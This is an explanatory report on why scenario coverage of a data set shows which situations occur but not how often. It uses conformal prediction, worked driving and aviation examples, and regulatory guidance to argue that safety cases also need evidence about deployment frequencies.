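# Why scenario coverage shows the support of the data and not the frequencies

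## What scenario coverage and statistical coverage mean

A learned system is software that gets its behaviour from training on data, such as a program that finds other vehicles in a camera image. Before such a system drives a car, guides an aircraft or shuts down a nuclear reactor, its maker has to argue that it is safe enough. That argument involves two quantities that engineers call "coverage", so this report uses their full names. Scenario coverage is the share of the kinds of situation the system should handle that appear at least once in a data set. When the system gives a set of possible answers instead of a single one, statistical coverage is the probability that the set contains the true answer for a new case.

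A maker may use one data set for both scenario coverage and statistical coverage. A data set with full scenario coverage contains every kind of situation, but an error bound computed from it may not hold in use, because the bound depends on how often each kind of situation occurs and scenario coverage shows only whether it occurs. Scenario coverage is therefore evidence about the support of the probability distribution, which is the set of situations with probability above zero.

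### From operating conditions to a catalogue

Every automated vehicle has an operational design domain, which is the set of conditions in which its designers mean it to work. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), the EU's approval law for fully automated vehicles, defines the domain through limits such as weather, place and time of day, and through features of the road or traffic that must be present or absent. The domain doesn't specify how often each condition occurs. If it includes rain, it is the same whether the vehicle meets rain on ten days a year or on two hundred.

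A domain is too broad to test directly, so engineers break it down in steps. *Scenarios for Development, Test and Validation of Automated Vehicles* (Menzel, Bagschik and Maurer, 2018) proposed three levels of scenario. A functional scenario is a sentence in ordinary language. In the paper's example, a car follows a truck through a curve on a two-lane motorway, and both keep to the right. A logical scenario replaces the words with variables and gives each variable a range. "Curve" becomes a radius, the lanes get a width, the vehicles get positions along the lane, and "follows" becomes the condition that the truck's position is greater than the car's. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), the operational design domain helps determine which variables the logical scenario needs and what their ranges are.

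A concrete scenario fixes every value, for example a lane width of 3.6 metres, a curve radius of 800 metres and a truck 45 metres ahead. Testers can run only concrete scenarios, and a logical scenario with continuous ranges yields infinitely many of them.

Menzel and colleagues allow a logical scenario to include a probability distribution for each range and correlations between ranges, but they require neither. Distributions are still optional in practice, and *On Scenario Formalisms for Automated Driving* (2025) describes ranges that only sometimes come with them. Ranges alone specify which values can occur (the support), so a logical scenario can be well formed without specifying how often those values occur.

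Engineers count scenarios by grouping them into classes, each of which is one combination of condition ranges. Rain at night on a motorway curve at 60 to 80 km/h is one scenario class, and rain at night on an urban road below 50 km/h is another. Driving round a motorway curve at 70 km/h on a rainy night, with a truck 45 metres ahead, is a concrete scenario in the first class. A scenario catalogue is a collection of concrete scenarios, and its builders usually want it to include every class. Four kinds of weather, three of light, five road types and four speed bands give 240 classes. A catalogue with at least one scenario from 228 of them has a scenario coverage of 95 per cent.

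That is only one way to define the measure. *Scenario Metrics for the Safety Assurance Framework of Automated Vehicles* (de Gelder, Singh and colleagues, 2025) reviews many definitions and sorts them by whether the measure is a percentage and whether a tester can realistically reach 100 per cent, two properties taken from earlier work on testing. The number of kilometres driven has neither property, since it has no upper limit. The share of classes with at least one member has both because it ignores every member after the first, so a class with one concrete scenario counts the same as a class with ten thousand.

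Frequency is measured separately, by the exposure rate of a scenario class. This is how often the system meets that class in use, per hour, per kilometre or per demand (an occasion on which a protection system has to act). ISO 26262, the functional safety standard for road vehicles, grades exposure coarsely. Its top grade, E4, is for situations that are almost certain to happen during a single drive, and each lower grade is for situations about ten times less frequent than the grade above. Other work uses recorded driving to estimate the expected number of encounters per hour. De Gelder and colleagues point out that such rates apply to classes and not to concrete scenarios, which have only a probability density because the probability of meeting one exact combination of continuous values is zero.

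If a vehicle meets 30 classified situations an hour, and an average of 0.3 an hour are motorway curves on wet nights, that class makes up 1 per cent of its cases. The deployment mix is the set of shares for all the classes. Software engineers use an older, more general term, the operational profile, for the probability distribution of inputs in actual operation.

The field has separate words for presence and frequency. It also has a third, representativeness, for how well a set of scenarios reflects what the vehicle will encounter. De Gelder and colleagues treat this as a different property from scenario coverage. Problems arise when a catalogue that scores well for presence is used in a calculation that needs frequency.

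### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction is a family of statistical methods that put an error bound around the output of any model. Split conformal prediction is the simplest to run. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (Angelopoulos, Barber and Bates, 2026) describes it in four steps. Suppose the model uses a camera image to estimate the distance to the truck ahead.

1. Train the model on one part of the labelled data and hold the rest back. The held-back part is the calibration set, with n cases whose true answers are known.
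2. Give each calibration case a score, a number that says how badly the model's output fits the true answer. Here the score is the gap between the estimated and the measured distance, in metres.
3. Choose a tolerable miss rate a. Sort the n scores from smallest to largest and take as the threshold the one in position ceil((n + 1)(1 − a)), where "ceil" means rounding up to a whole number.
4. For a new case, form the prediction set: every answer whose score would be no larger than the threshold.

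With 99 calibration cases and a miss rate of 0.1, the threshold is the 90th smallest score, because (99 + 1) × (1 − 0.1) = 90. If that score is 2.4 metres and the model predicts that the truck is 45 metres away, the prediction set runs from 42.6 to 47.4 metres. If the truck is actually 50 metres away, the case is a miss. The miss rate is the share of cases that are misses, and statistical coverage is one minus the miss rate.

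*Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025), which uses the method to decide when to raise an alert, justifies the choice of the 90th score with an argument about ranks. If all orderings of the 99 old scores and the new, still unknown score are equally likely, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100. It lies above the threshold only if its rank is 91 or more, which is true of ten of the 100 ranks. The probability of a miss is therefore exactly 10 per cent if no two scores are equal, and at most 10 per cent if some are. The formula includes the "+ 1" because the new case is ranked too.

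A poor model produces large scores, a large threshold and prediction sets too wide to be of much use, but the sets still contain the truth at the guaranteed rate. However, the number of calibration cases limits how low the miss rate can be set while keeping the threshold finite. With 99 cases and a tolerable miss rate of 0.005, the threshold would have to be the 100th smallest of 99 scores. No such score exists, so the threshold is infinite and the prediction set contains every possible answer. A finite threshold at a miss rate of one in 10,000 requires at least 9,999 calibration cases.

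### The guarantee and its condition

The guarantee is that the prediction set contains the true answer for the new case with probability at least 1 − a. It holds for any model, any number of calibration cases and any distribution, as long as the calibration cases and the new case are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them does not change their joint probability. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) writes this condition as an equality that must hold for every permutation of the n + 1 cases. Exchangeability justifies the step "all orderings are equally likely" in the argument about ranks.

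Independent draws from a single distribution are exchangeable. So are 100 recorded drives that someone shuffles before setting 99 aside for calibration and treating the last as new, even though each draw from a finite set changes what is left. Bhattacharyya and Barber (2024), in *Group-Weighted Conformal Prediction*, give a plainer version that is more useful for safety work, which states that the guarantee applies if the calibration cases come from the same distribution as the new case. Many ordinary events break this condition. *Black-Box Reliability Certification for AI Agents via Self-Consistency Sampling and Conformal Calibration* (2026) gives as examples an update to the system after calibration, which shifts the scores, and an adversary who picks queries after seeing the calibration set. Because the guarantee depends on this condition, *Conformal Prediction and Trustworthy AI* (2025)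 recommends checking the achieved miss rate on real outcomes, which also catches programming errors.

Even when the condition holds, the guarantee is only an average over possible calibration sets. For independent draws and continuous scores, the true miss rate for a particular set of 99 cases varies around 10 per cent with a standard deviation of about three percentage points, so two makers who follow the same procedure may end up with miss rates of 7 and 13 per cent.

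The more serious averaging is over the mix of cases. If the scenario classes have shares p₁, p₂, … in the distribution that the cases come from, and miss rates m₁, m₂, …, then the overall miss rate is the weighted sum p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …, and the guarantee limits only this sum. For example, if nine cases in ten are dry and in daylight, with a miss rate of 5 per cent, and the tenth is a wet night, with a miss rate of 55 per cent, the overall miss rate is 4.5 + 5.5 = 10 per cent. The guarantee still holds even though the system is wrong about the truck in more than half of the wet-night cases.

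Statistical coverage guaranteed on average is not guaranteed within any particular scenario class. Bhattacharyya and Barber describe a guarantee within every group as strictly stronger than an average one, and say that achieving it usefully requires a fairly large sample in each group.

### The claim that ties calibration data to deployment

A maker has to defend such a bound in its safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) uses a definition from the safety-critical industries, in which a safety case is a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment". The British nuclear industry formally adopted safety cases in 1965, other industries followed, and automated driving is now starting to use them. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026),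 a notice from the US road safety agency, lists a valid safety case among the requirements of the draft UN rules. The UN's vehicle standards forum approved rules for fully automated driving in June 2026, and UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reports that makers must demonstrate that their systems pose no unreasonable risk. The version under the 1958 treaty on vehicle regulations is not yet final, because a United Nations notice (2026) gives states six months to object, a period that runs into 2027.

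The words "in a given operating environment" matter because a safety case makes a claim about use, while the calibration scores are evidence about a data set. Feakins and colleagues criticise one published safety argument for an AI system because a claim in it rests directly on evidence, with no reasoning to explain why the evidence supports the claim. The same mistake is easy to make with a conformal bound. The evidence is 99 scores and a threshold, and the claim is a miss rate of at most 10 per cent on the road. The procedure that connects them is mathematical except for exchangeability, which is a fact about the world. The four steps can also be run on data from the wrong country or season, and the threshold they return will look just as plausible.

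"The calibration data match deployment" therefore has to stand in the safety case as a claim of its own, with its own evidence, and it has two parts:

- The same situations occur. Every scenario class that the system meets in use also has members in the calibration data.
- They occur in the same proportions. If a class makes up 1 per cent of cases in use, it makes up 1 per cent of the distribution that the calibration cases come from.

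In Bhattacharyya and Barber's notation, p is the share of a class in the calibration data and q is its share in use. The claim about situations requires p to be above zero wherever q is. The claim about proportions requires p to equal q for every class, unless the maker uses a weighted version of the procedure, which corrects for unequal shares by giving each case the weight q/p. Strictly, the cases within each class must match too. If the calibration data for wet motorway nights contain only drizzle and the vehicle meets downpours, equal shares for the class as a whole do not guarantee the bound.

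Scenario coverage is evidence for the claim about situations, and exposure rates are evidence for the claim about proportions. A catalogue can fully satisfy the first claim and still fail the second. De Gelder and colleagues make much the same distinction. In their framework, scenario coverage helps to show that testing has reached all the relevant operating contexts, exposure can supply weighting factors for the risk assessment, and monitoring after release can check the exposure figures used in the safety case.

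A catalogue that engineers built as a test suite probably lacks statistical coverage. Menzel and colleagues recommend varying scenarios on purpose because driving enough kilometres to validate a highly automated vehicle costs too much. The methods they mention for choosing concrete values include boundary value analysis, which picks values at the edges of a range, and combinatorial methods, which work through combinations of values. Both are sensible ways to find faults, but how often wet motorway nights appear in the catalogue then depends on the test plan and would match how often they occur on the road only by coincidence.

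## Why full scenario coverage leaves the error rate open

A conformal threshold limits the average miss rate when each class is weighted by its share of the catalogue, but people in and around the vehicle are exposed to the average weighted by how often each class occurs on the road.

### Two averages of the same miss rates

As before, p stands for a class's share in the calibration data, q for its share in use and m for its miss rate. If the cases within each class match, so that m is the same in the catalogue and on the road, the two averages at a given threshold are:

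- miss rate for the calibration mix = p₁m₁ + p₂m₂ + …
- miss rate in use = q₁m₁ + q₂m₂ + …

The conformal guarantee holds the first sum at or below the tolerable miss rate a and places no limit on the second.

Full scenario coverage adds only that every p is above zero. It doesn't constrain the q's, so the miss rate in use, which is the average of the class miss rates weighted by the q's, can lie anywhere between the lowest and the highest of them. It is close to the highest if nearly all cases in use come from the class the system handles worst, and close to the lowest if nearly all come from the class it handles best.

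The calibration sum limits the miss rate of even the worst class, but the limit is often too loose to be useful. Since p times m for a single class cannot exceed a, its miss rate m cannot exceed a/p. If the tolerable miss rate a is 10 per cent, a class that makes up half the calibration data can have a miss rate of at most 20 per cent, but a class that makes up 1/240 of the data can have any miss rate. In a catalogue of 240 classes with equal numbers of cases, the system could miss every case in 24 classes and none in the other 216, and the overall miss rate would be exactly 10 per cent. Dividing the domain more finely therefore makes scenario coverage look more thorough while loosening the limit that the average places on each class.

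### An example with two classes

Let the domain have just two classes, dry days (easy) and wet nights (hard), and let the score again be the error, in metres, in the estimated distance to the truck ahead. On dry days a score exceeds t metres with probability exp(−t), which makes the average error 1 metre. On wet nights the probability is exp(−t/3) and the average error is 3 metres. The maker fills the catalogue half with one class and half with the other, and wants a miss rate of 10 per cent. With plenty of calibration cases, the threshold settles at the solution of

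½ exp(−t) + ½ exp(−t/3) = 0.10,

which is 4.94 metres. At that threshold the system misses 0.7 per cent of the dry-day cases and 19.3 per cent of the wet-night cases. What it misses in use depends on where and when people drive it.

| Mix | Easy / hard | Calculation | Miss rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The catalogue | 50 / 50 | 0.5 × 0.7% + 0.5 × 19.3% | 10.0% |
| Night deliveries in a rainy city | 20 / 80 | 0.2 × 0.7% + 0.8 × 19.3% | 15.6% |
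| Daytime trips in a dry region | 90 / 10 | 0.9 × 0.7% + 0.1 × 19.3% | 2.6% |

Both classes occur in all three mixes, so each mix has a scenario coverage of 100 per cent. The miss rate rises by about 1.9 percentage points for every ten percentage points added to the share of wet nights. More calibration data from the same catalogue would not help, because ten million cases split 50/50 would also give a threshold of 4.94 metres.

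The catalogue's mix also affects the miss rate for each class, because it determines the threshold. A catalogue with 99 dry-day cases for each wet-night case still has full scenario coverage, but its threshold would be only 2.34 metres, and the system would miss 46 per cent of wet-night cases. The system's overall miss rate in the rainy city would be 39 per cent.

### Measured losses

In *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019) changed how often situations appeared in the test data without adding new ones. They used 1,503 measurements of the noise from aircraft wing sections and aimed for 90 per cent statistical coverage. On ordinary test data, statistical coverage averaged 90.2 per cent over 5,000 random splits. They then built a second test set by redrawing points from the first, favouring some values of two input variables. Statistical coverage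 fell to 82.2 per cent, so the miss rate rose from 9.8 to 17.8 per cent.

The error can go in either direction. Wang, Bakman and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Prediction Adaptive to Unknown Subpopulation Shifts*, calibrated an image classifier on 26 groups of photographs and tested it on 100 random mixes of them. Standard conformal prediction fell short of its 95 per cent target on some mixes and overshot it on others, depending on whether the mix favoured groups with high or low scores. Many of the mixes put most of the weight on a few groups, which is probably a larger change than most vehicles would encounter over a year.

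Over a single drive, though, such a concentrated mix is normal, because weather persists. A car that spends the morning in fog has a mix of 100 per cent fog. Taylor, Picón and Dhakal (2026), in *Weather Adaptive Autonomous Driving*, set the confidence threshold of a camera-based object detector with conformal risk control, a relative of split conformal prediction that can limit the expected share of objects missed in an image. They set the limit at 20 per cent. The calibration pool combined fog, rain, sand and snow images, with more images of fog than of any other condition. Yet with a single threshold for the whole pool, the detector missed 25.1 per cent of the objects in fog, and it exceeded the limit there in 98 per cent of 200 random splits of the data.

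Taylor and colleagues also report a larger, different kind of failure, in which a threshold calibrated on clear days missed 28 to 36 per cent of objects at night. Checking scenario coverage would have caught this failure, because the calibration data included no nights, but it could not have caught the failure in fog.

The overall miss rate also doesn't show how misses are distributed across groups. In forecasts of the course of Alzheimer's disease, *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?* (2026) found too much statistical coverage for the majority, whose course was easy to predict, and too little for a hard-to-predict minority, and these errors cancelled out in the total.

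### How far apart two mixes can be

A general bound on how far the error rate can shift uses the total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap. For two mixes of the same scenario classes, it equals half the sum of the absolute differences between p and q.

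The loss of statistical coverage is at most the total variation distance between the two distributions. Correia and Louizos (2025) give a short proof in *Non-exchangeable Conformal Prediction with Optimal Transport*. Fixing the calibration set also fixes the threshold, so "the new score is above the threshold" is a single event. By definition, the probabilities of that event under the two distributions differ by at most the total variation distance. This bound still holds after averaging over all possible calibration sets.

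Two distributions can have the same support and still have a total variation distance of almost 1. If one mix has 999 easy cases for each hard case and the other has the reverse, both contain both classes, but the distance between them is 0.998. For a more realistic example, suppose a catalogue has equal numbers of cases in 240 classes, while 95 per cent of the cases a vehicle meets come from 12 of those classes and the rest are spread equally over the other 228. The 12 classes make up 5 per cent of the catalogue, so the distance is 0.95 − 0.05 = 0.90. A maker who calibrated on the catalogue for a miss rate of 10 per cent could guarantee only that the miss rate in use is at most 10 + 90 = 100 per cent.

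The actual loss is usually much smaller than that. The 50/50 catalogue and the rainy city are 0.3 apart, so the bound allows a miss rate of up to 40 per cent, but the true rate is 15.6 per cent. *A comparative study of conformal prediction methods for valid uncertainty quantification* (2024) compared the bound with simulated results and found it too weak in general. One reason, according to Angelopoulos and colleagues, is that only the distributions of the scores matter, and these may be much closer together than the distributions of the cases. In the two-class example, the score distributions for the catalogue and the rainy city are only about 0.12 apart.

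Anyone who knows the miss rates of the classes can do better. The share that some classes gain between catalogue and road equals the share that others lose, and both equal the total variation distance. At worst, all the gain goes to the class with the highest miss rate and all the loss comes from the class with the lowest. The miss rate therefore changes by at most

(total variation distance) × (highest class miss rate − lowest class miss rate).

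For the rainy city this is 0.3 × 18.6 points, or 5.6 points, which is exactly the rise from 10.0 to 15.6 per cent.

Correia and Louizos call the distance impractical to estimate without access to the two probability densities, so they develop other measures. With scenario classes the calculation is simple, but it requires the q's, which a maker whose only evidence is scenario coverage doesn't have.

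### Samples that span and samples that copy

Statisticians have argued for more than a century about what makes a sample representative. In *Data Representativity for Machine Learning and AI Systems*, Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard (2022) identify two conflicting meanings among those in use. A sample may cover the input space, with at least one member of every relevant group in any proportion, or it may include every group at its true relative size in the population. A scenario catalogue is representative in the first sense.

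Most builders of machine learning data sets also seem to aim for coverage. Clemmensen and Kjærsgaard looked at 108 papers that introduced data sets in a special track of the 2021 NeurIPS conference. They found the idea that data should span the variety in a population in 61 per cent of the papers, and the idea that data should match the population's proportions in 14 per cent.

They then compared the two on US census data, predicting a person's income (on a logarithmic scale) from features such as age, education and working hours. They drew samples of about 31,300 people from about 156,500 Californians. The miniature reproduced the shares of 54 groups defined by age, sex and race, while the spanning sample over-represented people with unusual combinations of features. A model trained on the miniature had a mean squared error of 0.7915 on other Californians, almost the same as the 0.7912 of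 a model trained on all the data. The model trained on the spanning sample had an error of 0.8321, about 5 per cent higher.

Outside California the order was reversed. Across the other 49 states and Puerto Rico, the spanning sample gave the better model in 41 of 50 places, and that model's predictions also differed less between White and Native American people. The experiment used the samples for training, not calibration, so it measures accuracy and has no direct bearing on error bounds. It does suggest that engineers are right to build spanning samples for training and fault-finding, because a model trained on unusual cases performs better when the population changes. A miss rate, however, is an average over a particular population, so estimating one requires a sample with that population's proportions or a correction that gives the spanning sample those proportions.

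A list of classes is enough to check that a dataset includes every class. Checking that the dataset has the same proportions as the population requires knowing those proportions. The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) concludes that nobody can demonstrate that a sample is representative if the distribution of the population is unknown.

### If the system is equally good everywhere

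A maker might reply that the mix is irrelevant because the system performs equally well in every class. If all the m's are equal, the miss rate in use is indeed that common value whatever the q's are, and the sharper bound above gives a change of zero. Angelopoulos and colleagues state more generally that a guarantee that holds for each input separately also holds under any change in how often the inputs occur.

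Equal performance across classes is a property of the system, though, and a list of the classes in the catalogue is no evidence for it. Researchers who have checked have mostly found that performance varies. *Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) reports results for automated driving planners on a simulated catalogue with five routes for each of 44 scenario types. Most planners did well when another car cut in on a highway or when they had to merge into slow traffic, but most had trouble with accident sites, junctions without signals, leaving a parking space and giving way to emergency vehicles. A failed route is not the same as a conformal miss, but scores are unlikely to stay level across situations that differ this much in difficulty.

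A catalogue with so few routes per type could hardly show that failure rates are equal across types, even if they were. If a planner completes all five routes of one type, its true failure rate on that type could still be as high as 45 per cent, at the 95 per cent confidence level. Showing that the mix of types doesn't matter takes enough data to bound the failure rate on each type separately, which is much more than it takes to include every type.

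### If the catalogue oversamples the hard cases

The better reply is that engineers deliberately fill catalogues with hard scenarios, such as near-collisions and bad weather, so a system that passes should do better on ordinary roads. This happens in the dry region of the two-class example, where the maker promised an error rate of at most 10 per cent and the actual rate was 2.6 per cent.

Engineers can deliberately make scenarios harder. *Generating Safety-Critical Driving Scenarios from Role-Typed Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) describes a generator that edits driving scenes so that another vehicle endangers the automated one, while a collision remains avoidable. Two learned planners failed 5 to 15 percentage points more often on the edited scenes than on the originals. On 64 scenes in which the vehicle ahead brakes, increasing a single severity setting raised one planner's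 failure rate from 13 to 42 per cent.

The bound is cautious only if the classes with a larger share in the catalogue than in use have higher miss rates, on average, than the classes with a smaller share. To judge this, engineers need to know two things, the first being which classes are hard for this particular model. Their intuition about that is only partly reliable. *Bench2Drive-Plan* found that planners broadly agreed on which types were difficult but differed on individual types. *PlanT 2.0* (2025) tested how a planner reacted to roadworks in the CARLA driving simulator and found that it responded to the traffic cones. When the researchers removed the cones, the planner failed to react to the obstacle. When they moved the obstacle out of the planner's lane, it steered as if the obstacle were still in the way. Few engineers would have listed "the same obstacle, without cones" as a separate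 hard class. *Fail2Drive* (2026) found this kind of dependence in several models, whose driving often failed after minimal changes to familiar CARLA patterns.

The second piece of knowledge needed is that the hard classes are rarer in use than in the catalogue. Some hard situations are routine, although people tend to assume otherwise because dramatic situations are both hard and rare. Leaving a parking space was among the difficult types in *Bench2Drive-Plan*, where it would make up one route in 44, but a delivery van does it at every stop. A catalogue with equal numbers per type therefore undersamples that class for the van, even if it heavily oversamples accident sites, and the net effect could be to raise or lower the miss rate.

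Prediction sets can also be too wide. For the dry region, a threshold of 2.72 metres would have been enough to keep the miss rate at 10 per cent, so the maker's sets are 1.8 times as wide as they need to be. With that much uncertainty about the truck ahead, an automated vehicle may brake unnecessarily.

The reply reduces what the maker has to prove. In the two-class example, the maker doesn't need the exact share of wet nights, only good evidence that it is at most one half, and coarse exposure data might be enough for that. That limit is still a claim about frequencies, and the evidence for it has to come from real driving.

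## The case for covering the whole operational domain

Engineers who insist on full scenario coverage usually want to know whether the domain contains some combination of conditions in which nobody has tried the system, rather than what its error rate is. Data collected in proportion to use are a poor guide to whether such untested combinations exist.

If a scenario class makes up a share q of the cases in use, the probability that n independent cases include none from it is (1 − q)ⁿ, or about exp(−qn). If the class turns up once in 100,000 cases, a sample of 10,000 has a 90 per cent chance of missing it, and a maker who wants a 95 per cent chance of at least one example needs about 300,000 cases. When there are many rare classes, a sample will almost certainly miss some. In the earlier example of 240 classes, 12 classes account for 95 per cent of use and the other 228 share the rest equally.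 A sample of 5,000 cases from use would miss about 76 classes, giving a scenario coverage of 68 per cent.

A conformal bound does not reveal such a gap. If the system is wrong every time in the one-in-100,000 class, the overall miss rate rises by at most 0.001 percentage points, too little to notice against a bound of 10 per cent. The miss rate also counts every miss equally, although a miss in that class may be fatal. It is therefore reasonable to want evidence from each part of the domain, however rarely the system operates there. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) takes a strict form of this position, requiring every combination that could matter to appear in the data, regardless of its likelihood.

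An empty class is also beyond statistical repair, because reweighting needs at least one case to work on.

Checking coverage of the whole domain is also useful in practice because it lists the scenario classes that have no data. If the data contain no night driving on wet motorways above 80 km/h, for example, testers know what to drive or simulate next.

### Ways of counting

At the Dutch research organisation TNO, de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp (2024), in *Coverage Metrics for a Scenario Database*, proposed four measures of scenario coverage. The main one starts from a list of scenario categories, such as another car cutting in, and a list of tags that describe the domain. For each pairing of a category with a tag, the tester counts the scenarios, N, and caps the count at a chosen number n:

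scenario coverage = (sum of min(n, N) over all pairings) ÷ (n × number of pairings)

With n = 1, this measure is the share of pairings that occur at least once. Like the simple share of classes, it can reach 100 per cent only because it discards most of the information about frequency.

De Gelder and colleagues tried the measure on drone recordings of more than 40,000 kilometres of driving at six places on German motorways. They extracted over 200,000 scenarios in ten categories and used 18 tags. With n = 10, scenario coverage was 100 per cent. The rarest pairing, in which a car changed lane ahead of a vehicle in the next lane while another vehicle moved to the right, had 12 scenarios. The most common, following a vehicle cruising at a steady speed, had 102,308, and both counted in full. None of the 18 tags concerned weather or light, so the 100 per cent refers only to vehicle types, positions,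 speeds and manoeuvres.

The other three measures show how much of the recordings the scenarios account for. One is the share of recorded moments that fall within at least one scenario, another is the share of nearby road users who play a main part in one, and the last combines the two. About 75 per cent of the moments fell within a scenario. In the rest, no vehicle near the car fitted any of the ten categories, and adding a category for "no leading vehicle" would bring the figure to 100 per cent. A list with just two categories, driving on a motorway and driving elsewhere, would also reach 100 per cent, as the TNO team points out, so how informative that figure is depends on the categories in the list.

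Other measures are geometric and treat each case as a point in a space whose axes are the operating conditions. In the review by Stefani and colleagues, the simplest draws the tightest convex boundary around all the points, so it doesn't detect holes inside. Another draws a sphere around each point and adds up the volumes, but the result depends heavily on the chosen radius and can exceed 100 per cent. A third, kernel density estimation, smooths the points into a continuous density, which reveals thinly populated regions. Of the three, only this one uses frequencies, but they are frequencies in the data set. A thinly populated region may also be rare in use, or the engineers may have neglected it.

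### What regulators ask for

The European aviation regulator, EASA, asks for completeness and representativeness as separate properties of a data set. Its 2024 concept paper on machine learning covers systems that assist people or work with them in a team. It gives applicants a first set of objectives but is not yet definitive guidance.

The applicant assesses completeness by reviewing the data against the requirements and the operational design domain. One suggested method is to divide the input space into boxes, with finer divisions for the conditions that need them, and count the data points in each box. For representativeness, the applicant verifies that the data are "uniformly (according to the right distribution) and independently sampled from the input space". The suggested methods are statistical tests that compare distributions, such as the chi-square and Kolmogorov-Smirnov tests.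 EASA requires an assessment of both properties before deriving bounds on how the model will perform on unseen data, so completeness alone is not enough to support such a bound.

EASA also wants the test data to cover the whole domain "with the necessary level of completeness and representativeness", but these two requirements tend to conflict. One suggested completeness check is to project the data onto a two- or three-dimensional plot and look for clusters and empty areas. The applicant should thin out any cluster or add data elsewhere until the density is similar. But a cluster may be there because aircraft spend most of their time in those conditions, in which case thinning it out would make the data less representative.

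A single sample can have both properties if it is large enough. In the 240-class example, about 38,000 cases drawn from use would have a 95 per cent chance of including every class. Much rarer classes would require far more data, and EASA's paper does not settle how complete the data must be. For the evaluation of a trained model, it asks for coverage of "all pairs" of domain parameters, which is much less than all combinations. The earlier four-condition example has 240 combinations but only 95 pairs of values. Each concrete scenario contains six of these pairs, so a little over 20 well-chosen scenarios might cover all 95.

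A forthcoming aviation industry standard, ED-324/ARP6983, makes the same distinction. *How to design a dataset compliant with an ML-based system ODD?* (Cappi, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) applies the standard's draft concepts to a landing system. The paper describes completeness as the extent to which a data set covers the domain by the specified criteria. A data set is representative if it covers the full range of every parameter and "the distribution of each parameter matches the specified distribution".

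That definition has two gaps. Someone has to specify the reference distribution, and if they specify equal numbers in every interval, an evenly spread catalogue counts as representative regardless of how often each interval occurs in service. The definition also treats each parameter separately. A data set could match the rates in use, with rain at 10 per cent and night at 30 per cent, and still have any share of rainy nights from 0 to 10 per cent. Cappi and colleagues do note that the right distribution of weather may depend on the airport, since Toulouse and Montreal differ.

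EASA is now turning its guidance into rules. Its proposed specifications on AI trustworthiness respond to the EU's AI Act, and the Czech CAA's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025) gives their publication date as 10 November 2025.

The United Nations' 2021 framework for assessing automated driving requires test scenarios that adequately cover the operational design domain, according to de Gelder, Buermann and Op den Camp. The rules that the UN forum approved in June 2026 are built around a safety case and a safety management system, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), a summary of the proposed global regulation, also lists virtual, track and road tests, as well as monitoring after release, but mentions neither a required level of scenario coverage nor exposure rates. GlobalAutoRegs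 reports that in March 2026 a co-chair of the drafting group told the UN forum that the drafts relied more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass-or-fail tests. If the adopted text follows that description, a maker probably has to justify its account of which scenarios occur and how often in the safety case, with no fixed threshold for either.

### A grid for collision avoidance

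Stefani and colleagues at the German Aerospace Center turned EASA's idea of boxes into a procedure and tried it on VerticalCAS. VerticalCAS is a collision avoidance system under development that advises pilots to change or keep their vertical speed when another aircraft comes close. Five variables describe its situation, and the team divided the range of each into intervals, or bins.

| Variable | Range | Bins at first | Bins in the final grid |
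|---|---|---|---|
| Relative altitude of the other aircraft | −1,500 to 1,500 ft | 100 | 100 |
| Own vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 32 |
| Other aircraft's vertical speed | −3,200 to 3,200 ft/min | 32 | 1 |
| Time to closest approach | 0 to 60 s | 60 | 60 |
| Previous advice | nine values | 9 | 1 |

Each combination of bins is a scenario class, which gives 55,296,000 classes at first. The team then reduced two variables to a single bin each. They reduced the other aircraft's vertical speed because that aircraft always flies level in their scenarios. They reduced the previous advice because it keeps successive advice consistent and doesn't describe the geometry of the encounter. That leaves 100 × 32 × 60 = 192,000 classes.

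Next they removed combinations that cannot lead to a collision. With the other aircraft level, the vertical gap can close by at most 3,200 feet per minute, or about 53 feet per second. The study counts a vertical gap of less than 100 feet as a near collision, so the largest relative altitude that still matters t seconds before closest approach is

100 + 53.3 × t feet, up to the grid's limit of 1,500 feet.

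Ten seconds before closest approach, the altitude limit is 633 feet. Beyond about 26 seconds, the whole altitude range remains relevant. The team also removed encounters in which the aircraft are already moving apart vertically, for example when the other aircraft is above and the system's own aircraft is descending. This rule removes half of the 192,000 combinations, and the altitude limit removes about a fifth of the remainder, leaving 76,416.

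Both rules follow from the physics of the encounter and do not depend on how common a combination is. Stefani and colleagues considered statistical models of how the variables occur together, but such models cannot shrink a grid that must include every combination, however unlikely. A maker could use the models to drop combinations of negligible probability only if the certification authority accepted that relaxation.

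A combination counts as covered if at least one data point falls inside it. The team had 1.97 million rows of data from its earlier simulations, and these reached 6,455 of the 192,000 combinations, or 3.36 per cent. They reached 2,001 of the 76,416 relevant combinations, or 2.62 per cent. The percentage fell because the team had removed more than two thirds of the combinations that the data reached.

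The low figure is unsurprising because the earlier simulations had other purposes, and it does not indicate how well a sample of real encounters would fill the grid. It does show that a data set can be large without being varied. There were about 300 rows for every combination reached, probably because successive moments of one simulated encounter lie close together. The procedure also lists the 74,415 missing combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations until none is missing.

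Suppose a data set has exactly one data point in each combination of bins. The grid has as many combinations in which the aircraft climbs at 3,000 to 3,200 feet per minute as combinations in which it climbs at 0 to 200. A conformal threshold computed from this data set would give both ranges equal weight, although an airliner spends most of a long flight close to level. The data set would meet the strictest standard of scenario coverage, but its mix of scenarios would depend on where the team drew the bin boundaries. Halving the width of the bins for steep climbs would double the number of steep climbs in the calibration data, even if aircraft flew exactly as before.

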